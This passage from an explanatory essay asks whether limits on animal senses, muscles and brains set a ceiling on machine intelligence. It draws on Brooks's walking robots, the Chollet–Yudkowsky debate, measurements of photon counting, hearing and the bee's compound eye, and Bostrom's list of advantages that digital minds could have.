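3. Force balancing: a leg that meets too much resistance as it comes down backs off.
4. Leg lifting: a leg that bumps into something as it swings forward lifts higher on the next step.
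5. Whiskers: a touch on a whisker makes the front leg on that side lift higher before it hits the obstacle.
6. Pitch stabilisation: when the body tips steeply forwards or backwards, the heavily loaded legs stop backing off, which would otherwise make the robot sag.
7. Prowling: the robot walks only when its infrared sensors detect movement nearby.
8. Steering: the legs on the side of the movement take shorter strokes, so the robot turns towards it.

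A new layer leaves the older ones unchanged. It taps the wires between existing programs and either blocks a message or substitutes its own. If the higher layer stops sending, the override lapses after 0.08 seconds and the lower layer resumes control. The network contains no plan of the robot's body or map of the ground.

Genghis could walk over rough ground and follow a slow-walking person. Brooks tested its balancing layers on a flat surface with a single obstacle 5 centimetres high. Over 12 seconds, force balancing reduced the variation in the robot's pitch (its rocking from front to back) by 35%, and adding pitch stabilisation raised the reduction to 47%. The test was short and the course was easy, so the result is weak evidence of how Genghis would have performed in a meadow.

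Genghis could not learn, since Brooks had designed every layer by hand. It could not find its own energy or remember where it had been, and it followed people only as moving sources of infrared. By his own account, Brooks still did not know in 1990 how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together, how to combine evidence from several senses when a task required it, or how to automate the building of new behaviours.

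Another of his group's robots, Toto, could find its way around. It recognised walls, corridors and clutter, and each time it met a new landmark, an unused behaviour in its network became the marker for that place and was linked to the markers of neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that destination's marker through the links and guided the robot there. A later addition allowed Toto to work out where it was after getting lost. Toto showed that layered control could produce more than reflexes, although a bee does much more than this over several kilometres.

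Brooks summed up the principle by saying that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it often enough. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his 1991 statement that the state of the world largely determines what such a robot does. This goes against Landgrebe and Smith's assumption that a machine can cope only with surroundings that someone has modelled accurately. Genghis coped with uneven ground that nobody had modelled, though that ground was far less varied than a bee's surroundings.

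### Whether time in evolution measures difficulty in engineering

The timetable supports Brooks only if the time an ability took to evolve shows how hard it is to build. Nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years passed before there were any fish. Single cells can sense chemicals and swim towards food, but most of what evolved in that period was the machinery of the cell, photosynthesis and bodies made of many cells. Engineers don't have to repeat any of this, because they can buy motors and cameras.

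The later dates also pose a problem for Brooks. Insects appeared about 100 million years after the first fish, and humans about 450 million years after the first insects. If elapsed time measured difficulty, human intelligence would seem much harder to reach than insect intelligence once animals existed. Brooks could answer that most of those 450 million years went into better eyes, limbs and balance, and that reasoning came only at the end. That is plausible, but supporting it would take evidence beyond the dates.

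An ability may also evolve late for reasons other than difficulty. Reasoning, for example, may have appeared late because few animals would have gained much from it. Farming, writing and expert knowledge spread because people taught one another, with little change in their brains. The rapid progress of the last few thousand years therefore shows how fast culture can change, and is a poor guide to how long it takes to design a mind.

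Engineers also have options that evolution lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who wrote its reply to Chollet, points out that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small, useful changes leads there. People can still build steel skyscrapers and cars with wheels. Marshall and Barron's proposal to copy the bee's brain relies instead on evolution having already produced circuits that work. How much time this saves depends on how well people understand those circuits, and a wiring diagram alone does not show what a circuit does.

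Brooks's argument still supports a reasonable suspicion that sensing and moving are harder than they look, as Moravec's paradox also suggests, but it gives no reason to think they are impossible to engineer. Brooks calls human beings an "existence proof" that intelligent things are possible, and he built his robots because he thought his approach could eventually solve the whole problem.

### Brooks's forecasts in 2025 and 2026

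Brooks still thinks that animal-like machines are possible but a long way off. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeats that no AI system will reach the level of a mouse before 2030. He means a system with an ongoing existence, for which no day repeats another. He predicts that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will not arrive before 2048. He lists a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does as "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050.

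These are earliest dates, so they would be correct even if nobody ever built the machines. But someone who thought a robot dog impossible would have no reason to pick 2048, and Brooks does not write "never" even beside the hardest item. Brooks (2026) leaves the dates for the mouse and the dog unchanged in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in the middle of that year.

He has become more pessimistic about the pace of robotics. In January he wrote that his predictions had, on the whole, been a little too optimistic. By the middle of the year he was saying that robots able to help old people wash, get out of bed and use the toilet were much further away than 2028, the earliest date he had given. He explains this partly by saying that nobody funded the necessary basic research, and a delay caused by lack of money is not evidence of a ceiling on machine intelligence.

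In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the large sums being spent on training humanoid robots would not make them skilful with their hands. Scientific American reports his estimate that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. It contrasts this with a remark in March 2025 by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

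Brooks bases his pessimism on a distinction he drew in 1991. A robot is situated if it responds to the here and now of the world, and embodied if its physical actions change what it senses next. A talking robot face that reacts to a person's tone of voice is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that moves its limbs to stop spinning after somebody throws it into the air is embodied but not situated. A robot that helps an old person out of a chair has to be both, since it must follow what the person wants while controlling forces and momentum. According to Brooks, companies are training humanoids as if they were video game characters, and ignoring or trying to cancel out the forces and inertia of real bodies.

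This is a criticism of particular training methods. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, and he is confident that this will hold for the next ten years. He has also argued that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but admits that this argument "may not hold up". His judgement carries weight because one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. He also has a commercial interest, since his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete for some of the same work.

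Brooks does not treat the human body as the best possible design either, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that animal bodies set a ceiling on machine intelligence. He expects successful humanoids to have wheels, extra arms and eyes in their hands, and he notes that suction grippers already pick items from jumbled piles much better than jointed robot hands do. He suggests that the human hand may not be the best tool for most tasks, even in a world built for people.

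### Chollet's essay and the octopus

Chollet's 2017 essay, as quoted in MIRI's reply, starts from the claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. He adds that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised. A Go-playing program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a person in being a person.

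Chollet asks whether a newborn human brain would survive for more than a few days in an octopus's body, since even in a human body a brain relies on built-in expectations to begin taking control. Upbringing also matters. Chollet says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language later.

Chollet extends the argument from bodies to circumstances. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had one simple language, no writing and few intellectual challenges, and people with very high IQs today do not take over the world. So he thinks our surroundings now limit what we can do more than our brains do. He also thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. In his view, civilisation may build a superhuman AI, but that AI could not build a better one by itself, any more than a single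 person could.

The octopus example suggests that a brain may struggle with a body for which it did not evolve, but it does not show how far a brain could improve in a body that suits it. The example also concerns evolved brains, whereas engineers can design a machine's software and body together and replace either one. Chollet's comparison with a factory shows only that speeding up the conveyor belt stops helping once another part of the line becomes the bottleneck, and the owner can then improve that part as well.

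Chollet's own view of tools further weakens the link between intelligence and the body. If books and computers count as part of human intelligence, people have become far more capable over the past few thousand years with almost the same eyes and hands. A machine connected to laboratories, telescopes and factories could likewise gain new ways of sensing and acting, even if it never moved as well as a bee.

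### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answers the theorem first. It averages over every possible world, including lawless ones where the past is no guide to the future, and we do not live in such a world. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias, and has seen M heads and N tails, can use a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession:

probability that the next toss is heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

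Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1/6 after four heads and no tails, and gives heads a probability of about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but does badly with most other coins. Laplace's rule is more general because it can learn any fixed bias. A person is more general still, and will notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin with a one-third chance of heads. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem does not show that humans are the most general.

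Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the octopus. The part of the human brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always gives 73%. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but changes with new tosses. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, that estimate falls to about 13% after a thousand more tosses and just under 8% after ten thousand. If the brain works like Laplace's rule, it could slowly adapt to eight limbs. Which description is right is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky doubts that much depends on it. People at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, or could write a learning program to do it.

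Yudkowsky responds to the argument about upbringing by saying that children always grew up among other people, so human genes could come to rely on it. He argues that someone might still be able to design a mind that can do without company, even though evolution never produced one. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. Go has fixed rules and can be simulated perfectly, so it is far easier to practise than most of life. Yudkowsky expects this objection and asks why the difference should be one of kind rather than degree.

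He replies to the point about gifted people that all human brains are nearly the same size and design, so differences among them reveal little about what other designs could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon. This is his most effective reply to the argument from the body, because chimpanzees have keen senses and strong, agile limbs, so better senses and stronger limbs can hardly explain the gap between them and us. Chollet would attribute the gap to civilisation, but that leaves unexplained why humans built one and chimpanzees did not.

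Yudkowsky also doubts that a large group always outperforms a single mind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. The game shows that adding more people does not always make up for the lack of a better mind, though one game of chess is weak evidence about science or engineering.

The two men still disagree about how much experience of its surroundings a mind needs. Neither offers a measurement, so the example of the octopus cannot settle the question.

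### Barak's comments

The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected to dislike Chollet's essay but agreed with parts of it, though not with the word "impossibility" in its title. He accepts that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, and he mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose later life was rather sad. An algorithm with an IQ of 300 would therefore not impress him much.

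But Barak thinks that simulating even average people, in greater numbers and at higher speeds, would accelerate scientific discovery. He also rejects Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady rate. He thinks it is speeding up because each advance supplies tools for the next, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers and computers then help physicists. Yudkowsky is closer to Chollet on this point. He broadly accepts that science has progressed steadily in recent history, but he blames human bureaucracy and sees no reason why it should slow a single AI.

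Barak expects future progress to come from better tools and better understanding. He sees little use in thinking of computers as a new species, which he compares to the old habit of praying to the sea and the sun. Yet he sides with those who worry about AI, because people can already build systems whose behaviour they cannot predict and whose failures could be disastrous. His worry does not depend on whether such a system has a body or counts as intelligent in Chollet's sense.

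## The argument that animal senses and muscles are already near physical limits

Physicists and biologists have measured how well people and animals sense their surroundings since at least the 1940s, though neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measured anything. In some tasks, animals do almost as well as the laws of physics allow. The argument for a ceiling based on physical limits holds only if this is true of senses and muscles in general.

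The physicist William Bialek has spent much of his career studying senses that work near physical limits, such as eyes that count single particles of light, ears that pick up vibrations about as small as the random motion caused by heat, and sensors that respond to a change of a few thousandths of a degree. In *Optimization principles and the physical limits to biological function* (2004), Bialek calls the general idea that evolution has brought living things close to physical limits "perhaps dangerously mystical", but he uses it to predict how brains, rather than machines, process signals.

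### Counting photons

Light arrives in whole packets called photons, and no eye or camera can detect half of one. In the early 1940s Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne, working in New York, tested how close human sight comes to this limit. Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, explains their method, which works even though nobody knows exactly how many photons get through the eye to the retina. A dim flash delivers a random number of photons. Suppose that a person sees the flash whenever at least K of them arrive. Then

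P(seen) = Σ e^(−αI) × (αI)ⁿ / n!, summed over every n from K upwards

where I is the brightness of the flash and αI is the average number of photons that reach the retina. The constant α is unknown, but K alone determines how steeply the chance of seeing rises with brightness. Take a flash that someone sees 8% of the time and make it twice as bright. If one photon were enough, the person would see the brighter flash about 15% of the time. If it took six, the figure would be about 54%.

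The New York subjects' answers fitted a K of 5 to 7 photons. Those few photons were spread over such a wide area of the retina that hardly any receptor cell could have caught two, so a cell must be able to respond to a single photon. Baylor and colleagues later recorded such responses directly, in toads and then in monkeys.

People need several photons because the receptors sometimes give false signals. Heat occasionally makes a molecule of rhodopsin, the light-catching pigment, change shape as if a photon had struck it. This happens to a given molecule about once in a thousand years, but a receptor cell contains a billion molecules, so it gives roughly one false signal a minute. Aho and colleagues tested this explanation by getting toads to strike at worm-like objects in dim flashes of light. Colder toads struck reliably in dimmer light, and the improvement matched the fall in false signals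 that Baylor's group had measured in the receptor cells. So heat in the pigment sets the limit on a toad's sight in dim light, and its brain loses very little of the information from the eye.

It is harder to establish whether a person can perceive a single photon. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a crystal that produces photons in pairs. One photon of each pair went to a camera and the other towards the subject's eye, so the researchers could use the camera's record to identify the trials with a single photon. Three young men sat in the dark for about 40 minutes before each session. In each trial they heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart, said which one had come with the light, and rated their confidence. In the 2,420 single-photon trials, out of 30,767 trials, they were right 51.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.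 When they were highly confident, they were right 60% of the time.

A score of 51.6% is better than it looks. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that, after losses in the equipment and the eye, only about 6% of those trials produced a signal in the retina. A perfect brain would get those right and guess half of the rest correctly, for a score of 53%. But guessing on every trial would give a score of at least 51.6% about one time in 18. The result for confident answers is much less likely to be luck, though it was significant only when the team pooled the three men's answers. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (2017) mentions another experiment with a single-photon source, in which people detected hardly any photons. It is well established that receptor cells detect single photons, but much less certain that people do.

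### Hearing, echoes and the fly's sense of motion

At the threshold of hearing, the human eardrum moves by about a picometre, a hundredth of the width of a hydrogen atom. Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025), in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, accept this figure, which comes from laser measurements, and check it with a short calculation. The faintest audible sound delivers about 10⁻¹² watts per square metre. The eardrum's area is about half a square centimetre, so if the ear needs a fifth of a second to register the sound, it receives about 10⁻¹⁷ joules in that time, comparable to the light energy needed for seeing.

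Heat alone shakes the hair bundles, the tiny sensors of the inner ear, by about a nanometre, a thousand times as far as the eardrum moves at the threshold of hearing. This has led to the claim that people can hear sounds fainter than the thermal noise in their own ears. Bergevin and colleagues consider the claim unclear. The two movements happen in different parts of the ear, and the energy that reaches the eardrum is still about 2,000 times the typical energy of a single random thermal motion. The ear is very sensitive, but it is harder to show that it has reached a physical limit.

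Ears also contain an amplifier, but amplification may not overcome thermal noise. For *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles*, Song, Lee and Ahn (2015) built a mechanical sensor that works on the same principle. They found that feedback made the sensor more sensitive and better at picking out one frequency, but also heated it and added noise, so the weakest force it could detect stayed the same. The sensor faced much the same difficulty as the ear, as one would expect if the difficulty comes from physics.

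The most surprising case is the precision with which bats time echoes. James Simmons and colleagues placed bats at the foot of a Y-shaped platform with a loudspeaker on each arm. Microphones picked up the bats' calls, and the loudspeakers played them back as artificial echoes. The delay was constant on one side and alternated between slightly longer and slightly shorter on the other. The bats learned to step towards the alternating side, and could do so even when the delays differed by only 10 to 50 billionths of a second, equivalent to a difference in distance of less than a hundredth of a millimetre. Bialek reports that an ideal detector would have done about as well in the same background noise, and that this remained true when the experimenters added more noise.

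Flies, whose eyes work much like a bee's, come close to a limit in judging motion. Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck recorded from a single neuron in a fly's brain while a pattern in front of the fly jumped sideways. From the neuron's first 30 milliseconds of activity they could distinguish jumps that differed by about 0.12 degrees, roughly twice the smallest difference that noise in the fly's receptors would allow. Bialek's estimate of that smallest difference uses the ratio of signal to noise:

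SNR ≈ N × (δθ/φ)² × C² × R × τ

where N is the number of receptors, δθ the angle of the jump, φ the angle over which the lens blurs a point, C the contrast of the pattern, R the rate at which each receptor counts photons, and τ the time available. The receptors themselves are also excellent. Bialek's *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology* (2015) describes them as nearly ideal photon counters at rates of up to about 100,000 a second.

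These examples are hand-picked successes, and Bialek worries that they might remain a list of unrelated cases. People come close to the statistical limit when they judge motion in films of random dots, but only under some conditions, and they combine information poorly over many frames. Nobody knows why a fly needs such precise estimates of motion. The evidence shows that evolution can reach a physical limit in particular tasks, but not that it usually does.

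### Muscle against motor

Muscle gives the argument much less support. According to *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (2023), mammalian muscle can pull with up to 0.35 megapascals, or about 3.6 kilograms of force per square centimetre of cross-section, but can sustain less than a third of that. A human biceps delivers about 50 watts per kilogram continuously and 100 to 400 at its peak, and turns about 40% of the energy it uses into work.

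Electric motors already compete with muscle on power for their weight. *The biohybrid autonomous robots (BAR)* (2025) gives 170 to 500 watts per kilogram for motors and 40 to 225 for muscle, with a peak of 1,000 for muscle. So a motor can usually produce more power per kilogram over a long period, though the best muscle may produce more in a short burst. These comparisons depend on which parts one weighs, since a motor needs a battery and often gears, and a muscle needs a heart and lungs. Efficiency also depends on which parts one includes. *The unique biology of catch muscles* (2025) puts motors and engines at 30% to 95%, but complete machines at 30% at best.

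Engineers have also made artificial muscle. *Human-muscle-inspired single fibre actuator with reversible percolation* (2022) describes a fibre that contracts further than typical natural muscle, pulls harder for its thickness and delivers more power for its weight. This is a single fibre rather than a working arm, but it shows that physics allows more force and power than natural muscle produces.

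### Brains made of neurons

The argument extends from senses and muscles to the brain. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article, Douglas Fox asks whether physics prevents neurons from supporting much more intelligence than people already have. He discusses three obvious ways to improve a brain, each with a drawback.

- **A larger brain** needs more energy and longer connections. An elephant's brain is five million times larger than a bee's, and signals take over a hundred times longer to cross it. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest.
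- **Faster signals** need thicker fibres. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Thicker fibres also take up space and push the parts of the brain further apart.
- **Smaller neurons** could sit closer together, but they are less reliable. A neuron produces electrical pulses by opening tiny protein valves, which heat can also open by accident. A thick fibre has enough valves to outvote a faulty one. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated that fibres become impossibly noisy at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest in the brain probably misfire about six times a second already, and slightly thinner ones would misfire over a hundred times.

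Laughlin concludes that the fibres in the brain's grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit". But he expects intelligence to meet diminishing returns, and doubts that it has a hard limit like the speed of light. Primates have also evolved a way to avoid some of the drawbacks of larger brains. Their neurons barely grow as the brain gets larger, whereas rodent neurons do, so a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

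The article also reports an argument from the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth. Although the brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement, which suggests a mature design with little left to improve. But all these circuits are made of neurons, so their similarity isn't evidence of what other materials could do. The article notes that engineers can abandon a type of transistor that has reached its limit, while evolution has to keep modifying parts that are half a billion years old.

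### The bee's eye worked out

Measuring an animal against a physical limit can mislead when the limit depends on the animal's own body, as it does in a bee's eye. Each eye of a worker honey bee has about 5,500 units, each with a lens, or facet, on the surface. The receptors behind a facet share one small field of view, so each unit contributes roughly one dot to the picture.

Light spreads out when it passes through a narrow opening, an effect called diffraction, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. The disc has an angular width of roughly

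θ ≈ λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the width of the lens, and θ is in radians (one radian is about 57.3 degrees). For green light of 0.5 micrometres and a facet of 25 micrometres, θ is 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. That is more than twice the width of the full Moon. Land and Chittka (2013), in *Vision*, get the same result. The assumed facet width is realistic too, since *Bumblebee visual allometry results in locally improved resolution and globally improved sensitivity* (2019) gives just over 25 micrometres for the largest facets of two honey bees. The formula describes the best case, and Rigosi, Wiederman and O'Carroll (2017), in *Visual acuity of the honey bee retina*, measured about 1.9 degrees at the front of the eye.

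Wider facets would blur the picture less, but fewer of them would fit on the eye. On a round eye of radius R, neighbouring facets point in directions D/R apart. It is pointless to space them more finely than the blur, and wasteful to space them much more coarsely, so a well-designed eye has D/R ≈ λ/D. This gives

R ≈ D² / λ ≈ λ / θ²

For 25-micrometre facets, the calculated radius is 1.25 millimetres. According to *Spatial Vision and Visually Guided Behavior in Apidae* (2019), the facets of a real bee point about 0.9 degrees apart vertically and 1.6 degrees apart horizontally. These angles correspond to radii of roughly 1.6 and 0.9 millimetres, one above and one below the calculated value. The bee's eye is close to the best possible for its type and size.

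Suppose that a bee needed human sharpness, which is about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree or 0.00029 radians. The same formulas give:

1. Facet width: 0.5 micrometres ÷ 0.00029 = about 1.7 millimetres.
2. Radius of the eye: 1.7 millimetres ÷ 0.00029 = about 5.9 metres.

Land and Chittka calculate that a compound eye as sharp as the human eye would be 12 metres across. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* repeats a much smaller estimate by Kuno Kirschfeld from 1976, of an eye one metre across with a million facets. The estimates probably differ because human sight is sharpest only near the centre of gaze, so a compound eye would need large facets in only one part to match it. Dragonflies have such a patch, with facets that point as little as 0.24 degrees apart. Land's *The Resolution of Insect Compound Eyes* (1997) concludes that no compound eye of realistic size could do better.

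Yet a person can resolve one arcminute with a pupil about 2.5 millimetres wide, and by the formula a 1.7-millimetre lens would be enough. The same law of diffraction applies to human and bee eyes, but the human eye uses the full width of one lens for every direction at once, with more than 100 million receptors behind it, while a compound eye needs a separate lens for each direction. To see twice as sharply, a compound eye has to become four times as wide, whereas a single lens only has to double in width.

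### Sorting the cases

Diffraction is a physical limit because it applies to any lens of a given width. The bee's blurred picture comes from a design limit, which follows from a particular body's size, materials or layout and disappears if these change. One can test the other cases by asking how much of the limit would remain in a different body.

| Case | What physics imposes on any device | What depends on the animal's body |
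|---|---|---|
| Bee's sharpness of sight | A lens of width D blurs by about λ/D | Lenses of 25 micrometres, each facing one way |
| Sight in dim light | Photons arrive whole and at random | Pigment at body temperature; photons lost inside the eye |
| Hearing | Heat shakes every detector | Very small, light sensors at body temperature |
| Fly's sense of motion | Photons arrive at random | Lens width, number of receptors, time to respond |
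| Muscle | No limit shown near muscle's force or power | The strength and packing of its proteins |
| Thin nerve fibres | Reliable switching costs energy | Protein valves that heat can open |

Most of the best-known results describe a brain that makes nearly optimal use of its sense organ. The fly's brain is within about a factor of two of the limit for a fly's eye, but a lens twice as wide would halve the blur, which alone would quadruple the signal-to-noise ratio in Bialek's formula. The limit also depends on temperature. A toad sees better when it is cold, and engineers routinely cool their light detectors.

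Insects can partly overcome a limit in the design of their eyes. AOP's *The weevils in the detail* (2017) reports the discovery that the receptors in insect eyes move rapidly behind their fixed lenses, which gives the animals a sharper image than the lenses alone would suggest.

Engineers have far surpassed animal senses by changing the size and layout of the sensor. The Hubble Space Telescope has a mirror 2.4 metres wide, so diffraction limits its resolution to about 0.04 arcseconds, about 1,400 times finer than human sight. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, made its first detection in 2015 from a change of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres in the length of its four-kilometre arms. That is roughly 250,000 times smaller than the movement of an eardrum at the threshold of hearing. LIGO's mirrors weigh 40 kilograms each, so heat shakes them far less than it shakes a hair bundle. Other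 instruments detect radio waves and X-rays, which no animal can see.

Eyes and machines are closer in their ability to detect single photons, because one photon is the least light that anything can detect. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2013) describes the eye as matching the best man-made detectors. But in the experiment by Tinsley and colleagues, the camera registered single photons reliably enough to sort the trials, while the three men did only slightly better than chance.

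### Whether the combination is the limit

A defender of the ceiling can reply that these instruments, such as LIGO, are expensive and each do only one thing. The human visual system copes with light levels that differ by a factor of about a billion, and a bee carries its eyes, brain and fuel on one small body. The same argument applies to muscle, because engineers had not matched its combination of power for its weight, efficiency, versatility and self-repair, according to *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* (2017). Conventional motors also don't shrink well to microscopic size.

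This is the best reply available, and it matters to anyone building a robot the size of a bee, but it describes only what engineers have achieved so far. Establishing a ceiling would require showing that no device of a given size and power use could do better than the animal, and none of the measurements above tests this. Animals also make compromises. A compound eye, for example, loses sharpness as it adapts to the dark, while a machine could carry separate cameras for day and night.

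The bee's eye suggests how the missing calculation might go. Its surface covers about 2.4 square millimetres. A single round lens of that area would be about 1.75 millimetres wide, which is wide enough to match the sharpness of human vision. But Land and Chittka put the narrowest useful receptor at about one micrometre, so the receptors would have to sit about 3.5 millimetres behind the lens to separate points one arcminute apart. The eye would then be too deep for a bee's head, and it would see much less of the surroundings at once. A compound eye suits an animal that needs a wide view from a very small head, but a machine with room for a few more millimetres could use a single-lens eye instead.

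## The argument that limits on animals do not bind machines

The size and layout of a bee's eye blur its vision, but a camera need not have the same size or layout. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about whole minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces his list of ten advantages that a digital mind could have over a human one. Bostrom compares machines with people, but most of the list also applies to bees, because their brains consist of neurons too.

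### Bostrom's ten advantages

Five of the advantages come from hardware.

| | Human brain | Machine | Source of the brain's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second | The way nerve cells fire |
| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second, using light | The way nerve fibres carry pulses |
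| Number of parts | Just under 100 billion neurons | As many processors as a warehouse or more can hold | Room in the skull and energy from food |
| Memory | Four or five items in mind at once; by one estimate, a billion bits over a lifetime | Potentially far more of both | Partly unknown |
| Reliability and sensors | Tires within hours and decays over decades | Does not tire; engineers can add millions of sensors | Living tissue |

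Because neurons are slow, a brain that does something in under a second cannot go through much more than a hundred steps in a row, so it has to do many things at once. A computer can work in parallel too, but it can also run long chains of steps quickly, and many useful programs need such chains.

Slow signals limit how large a brain can be while still working as one unit. If a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, then at 120 metres a second the parts can be at most 0.6 metres apart, and a sphere of that width has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. A human brain fills only about a hundredth of that volume, but most of its fibres are much slower than 120 metres a second. The delays already matter in very large animals. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, they force an elephant to move more slowly and rely less on reflexes.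 Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet the 10-millisecond limit.

The other five advantages come from software. Engineers can change one part of a program and see what happens, which is much harder with a living brain. They can copy a program with everything it has learned, whereas a human baby is born helpless and without its parents' knowledge. Copies with the same goal would avoid many of the quarrels that slow down human groups. A billion copies could pool their memories every hour, although Bostrom notes that this would require a standard format for memories. Finally, people have built-in machinery for seeing and using language, and a digital mind could have equally specialised machinery for engineering or business strategy.

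Biology fixes some of these limits more firmly than others. No neuron can fire a billion times a second, and no animal can copy what it has learned straight into another animal's brain. The number of neurons is more flexible, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human one. What limits working memory is less clear, and Bostrom admits that comparing it directly with a computer's memory would be misleading.

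Machines have limits of their own. A computer with twice as many processors needs more than twice as many connections to keep them in quick contact, so in *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts expects communication to become a growing bottleneck as computers get larger. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that extra copies help only with work that can be split into parallel tasks, and that they must also put effort into communicating.

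The numerical gap between animals and machines is widest in speed, but Toby Walsh doubts that speed alone makes anything more intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, he adapts an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. That is surely true of dogs, but if a machine could already reason as well as a person, running it 10,000 times faster would let it do more than a year's thinking in an hour.

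Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares derive the figure of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the fastest neurons at a hundred pulses a second. Even if the work of one pulse took a thousand switches in a row, the machine would be 10,000 times faster. The estimate covers transmitting a pulse but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, for which they say there is no agreed figure. It is also only an estimate of what hardware allows, and somebody would still have to find the right program.

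Yudkowsky has written that the brain computes about half a million times less energy-efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes this, and *Brain Efficiency* argues that if brains are extremely efficient, then an economical AI would have to resemble one. But efficiency limits only how much thinking a device can do per watt, and a large data centre can use more than a million times the roughly 20 watts that a human brain runs on.

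### Limits of time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the Princeton cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths explains many features of human intelligence as ways of coping with three limits. People have little time to learn, a brain of fixed power, and no way to copy its contents directly to anyone else. Griffiths says these limits apply to all animals but not to all intelligent systems.

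People have to learn from few examples because their time is limited. Even a full lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and a person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would probably be killed before learning to do so. They manage because evolution has given them useful expectations in advance. Engineers can often collect more data instead. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly what a person would produce by talking without a break for 5,000 years.

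Limited computation forces people to break problems into parts. Twenty moves are enough to solve any Rubik's cube, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and a computer stores them in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their whole method fits in a short booklet. Griffiths describes the choice of how much to think with a formula:

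value of a computation c = max over a of E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

Here a is an action, x is its outcome, u(x) is how good that outcome is, and E_c is the average one expects based on computation c. More thinking gives better estimates but takes more computation. When computing power is scarce, a rule of thumb that sometimes fails may be the best choice. A machine with plenty of computing power has less need of such rules because it can work the problem out further.

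People need teaching, writing and perhaps language itself because they can pass on what they learn only slowly and in part. An engineer, by contrast, can copy a trained program exactly.

Griffiths concludes that machines may have a different kind of intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying they will surpass people. He also says that a machine will face all three limits if its job imposes them, as with a space probe that has to make its own decisions with little power and a slow link to Earth. A robot bee would face similar limits because it would have to carry its own battery and computer and react in a fraction of a second. A computer in a building is therefore the most free of animal limits, and a machine that has to do what a bee does is the least free. Even so, the robot's makers could train its software on a large computer and copy it into every robot, which no bee can do for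 its offspring.

### Birds and aircraft

Opponents of a ceiling often compare thinking machines with aircraft. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so in 1976, in a passage quoted in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). He argued that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of flight before people mastered it, and that animal brains likewise show that people can build an intelligent machine. Further facts are needed to show that such a machine could surpass animal brains.

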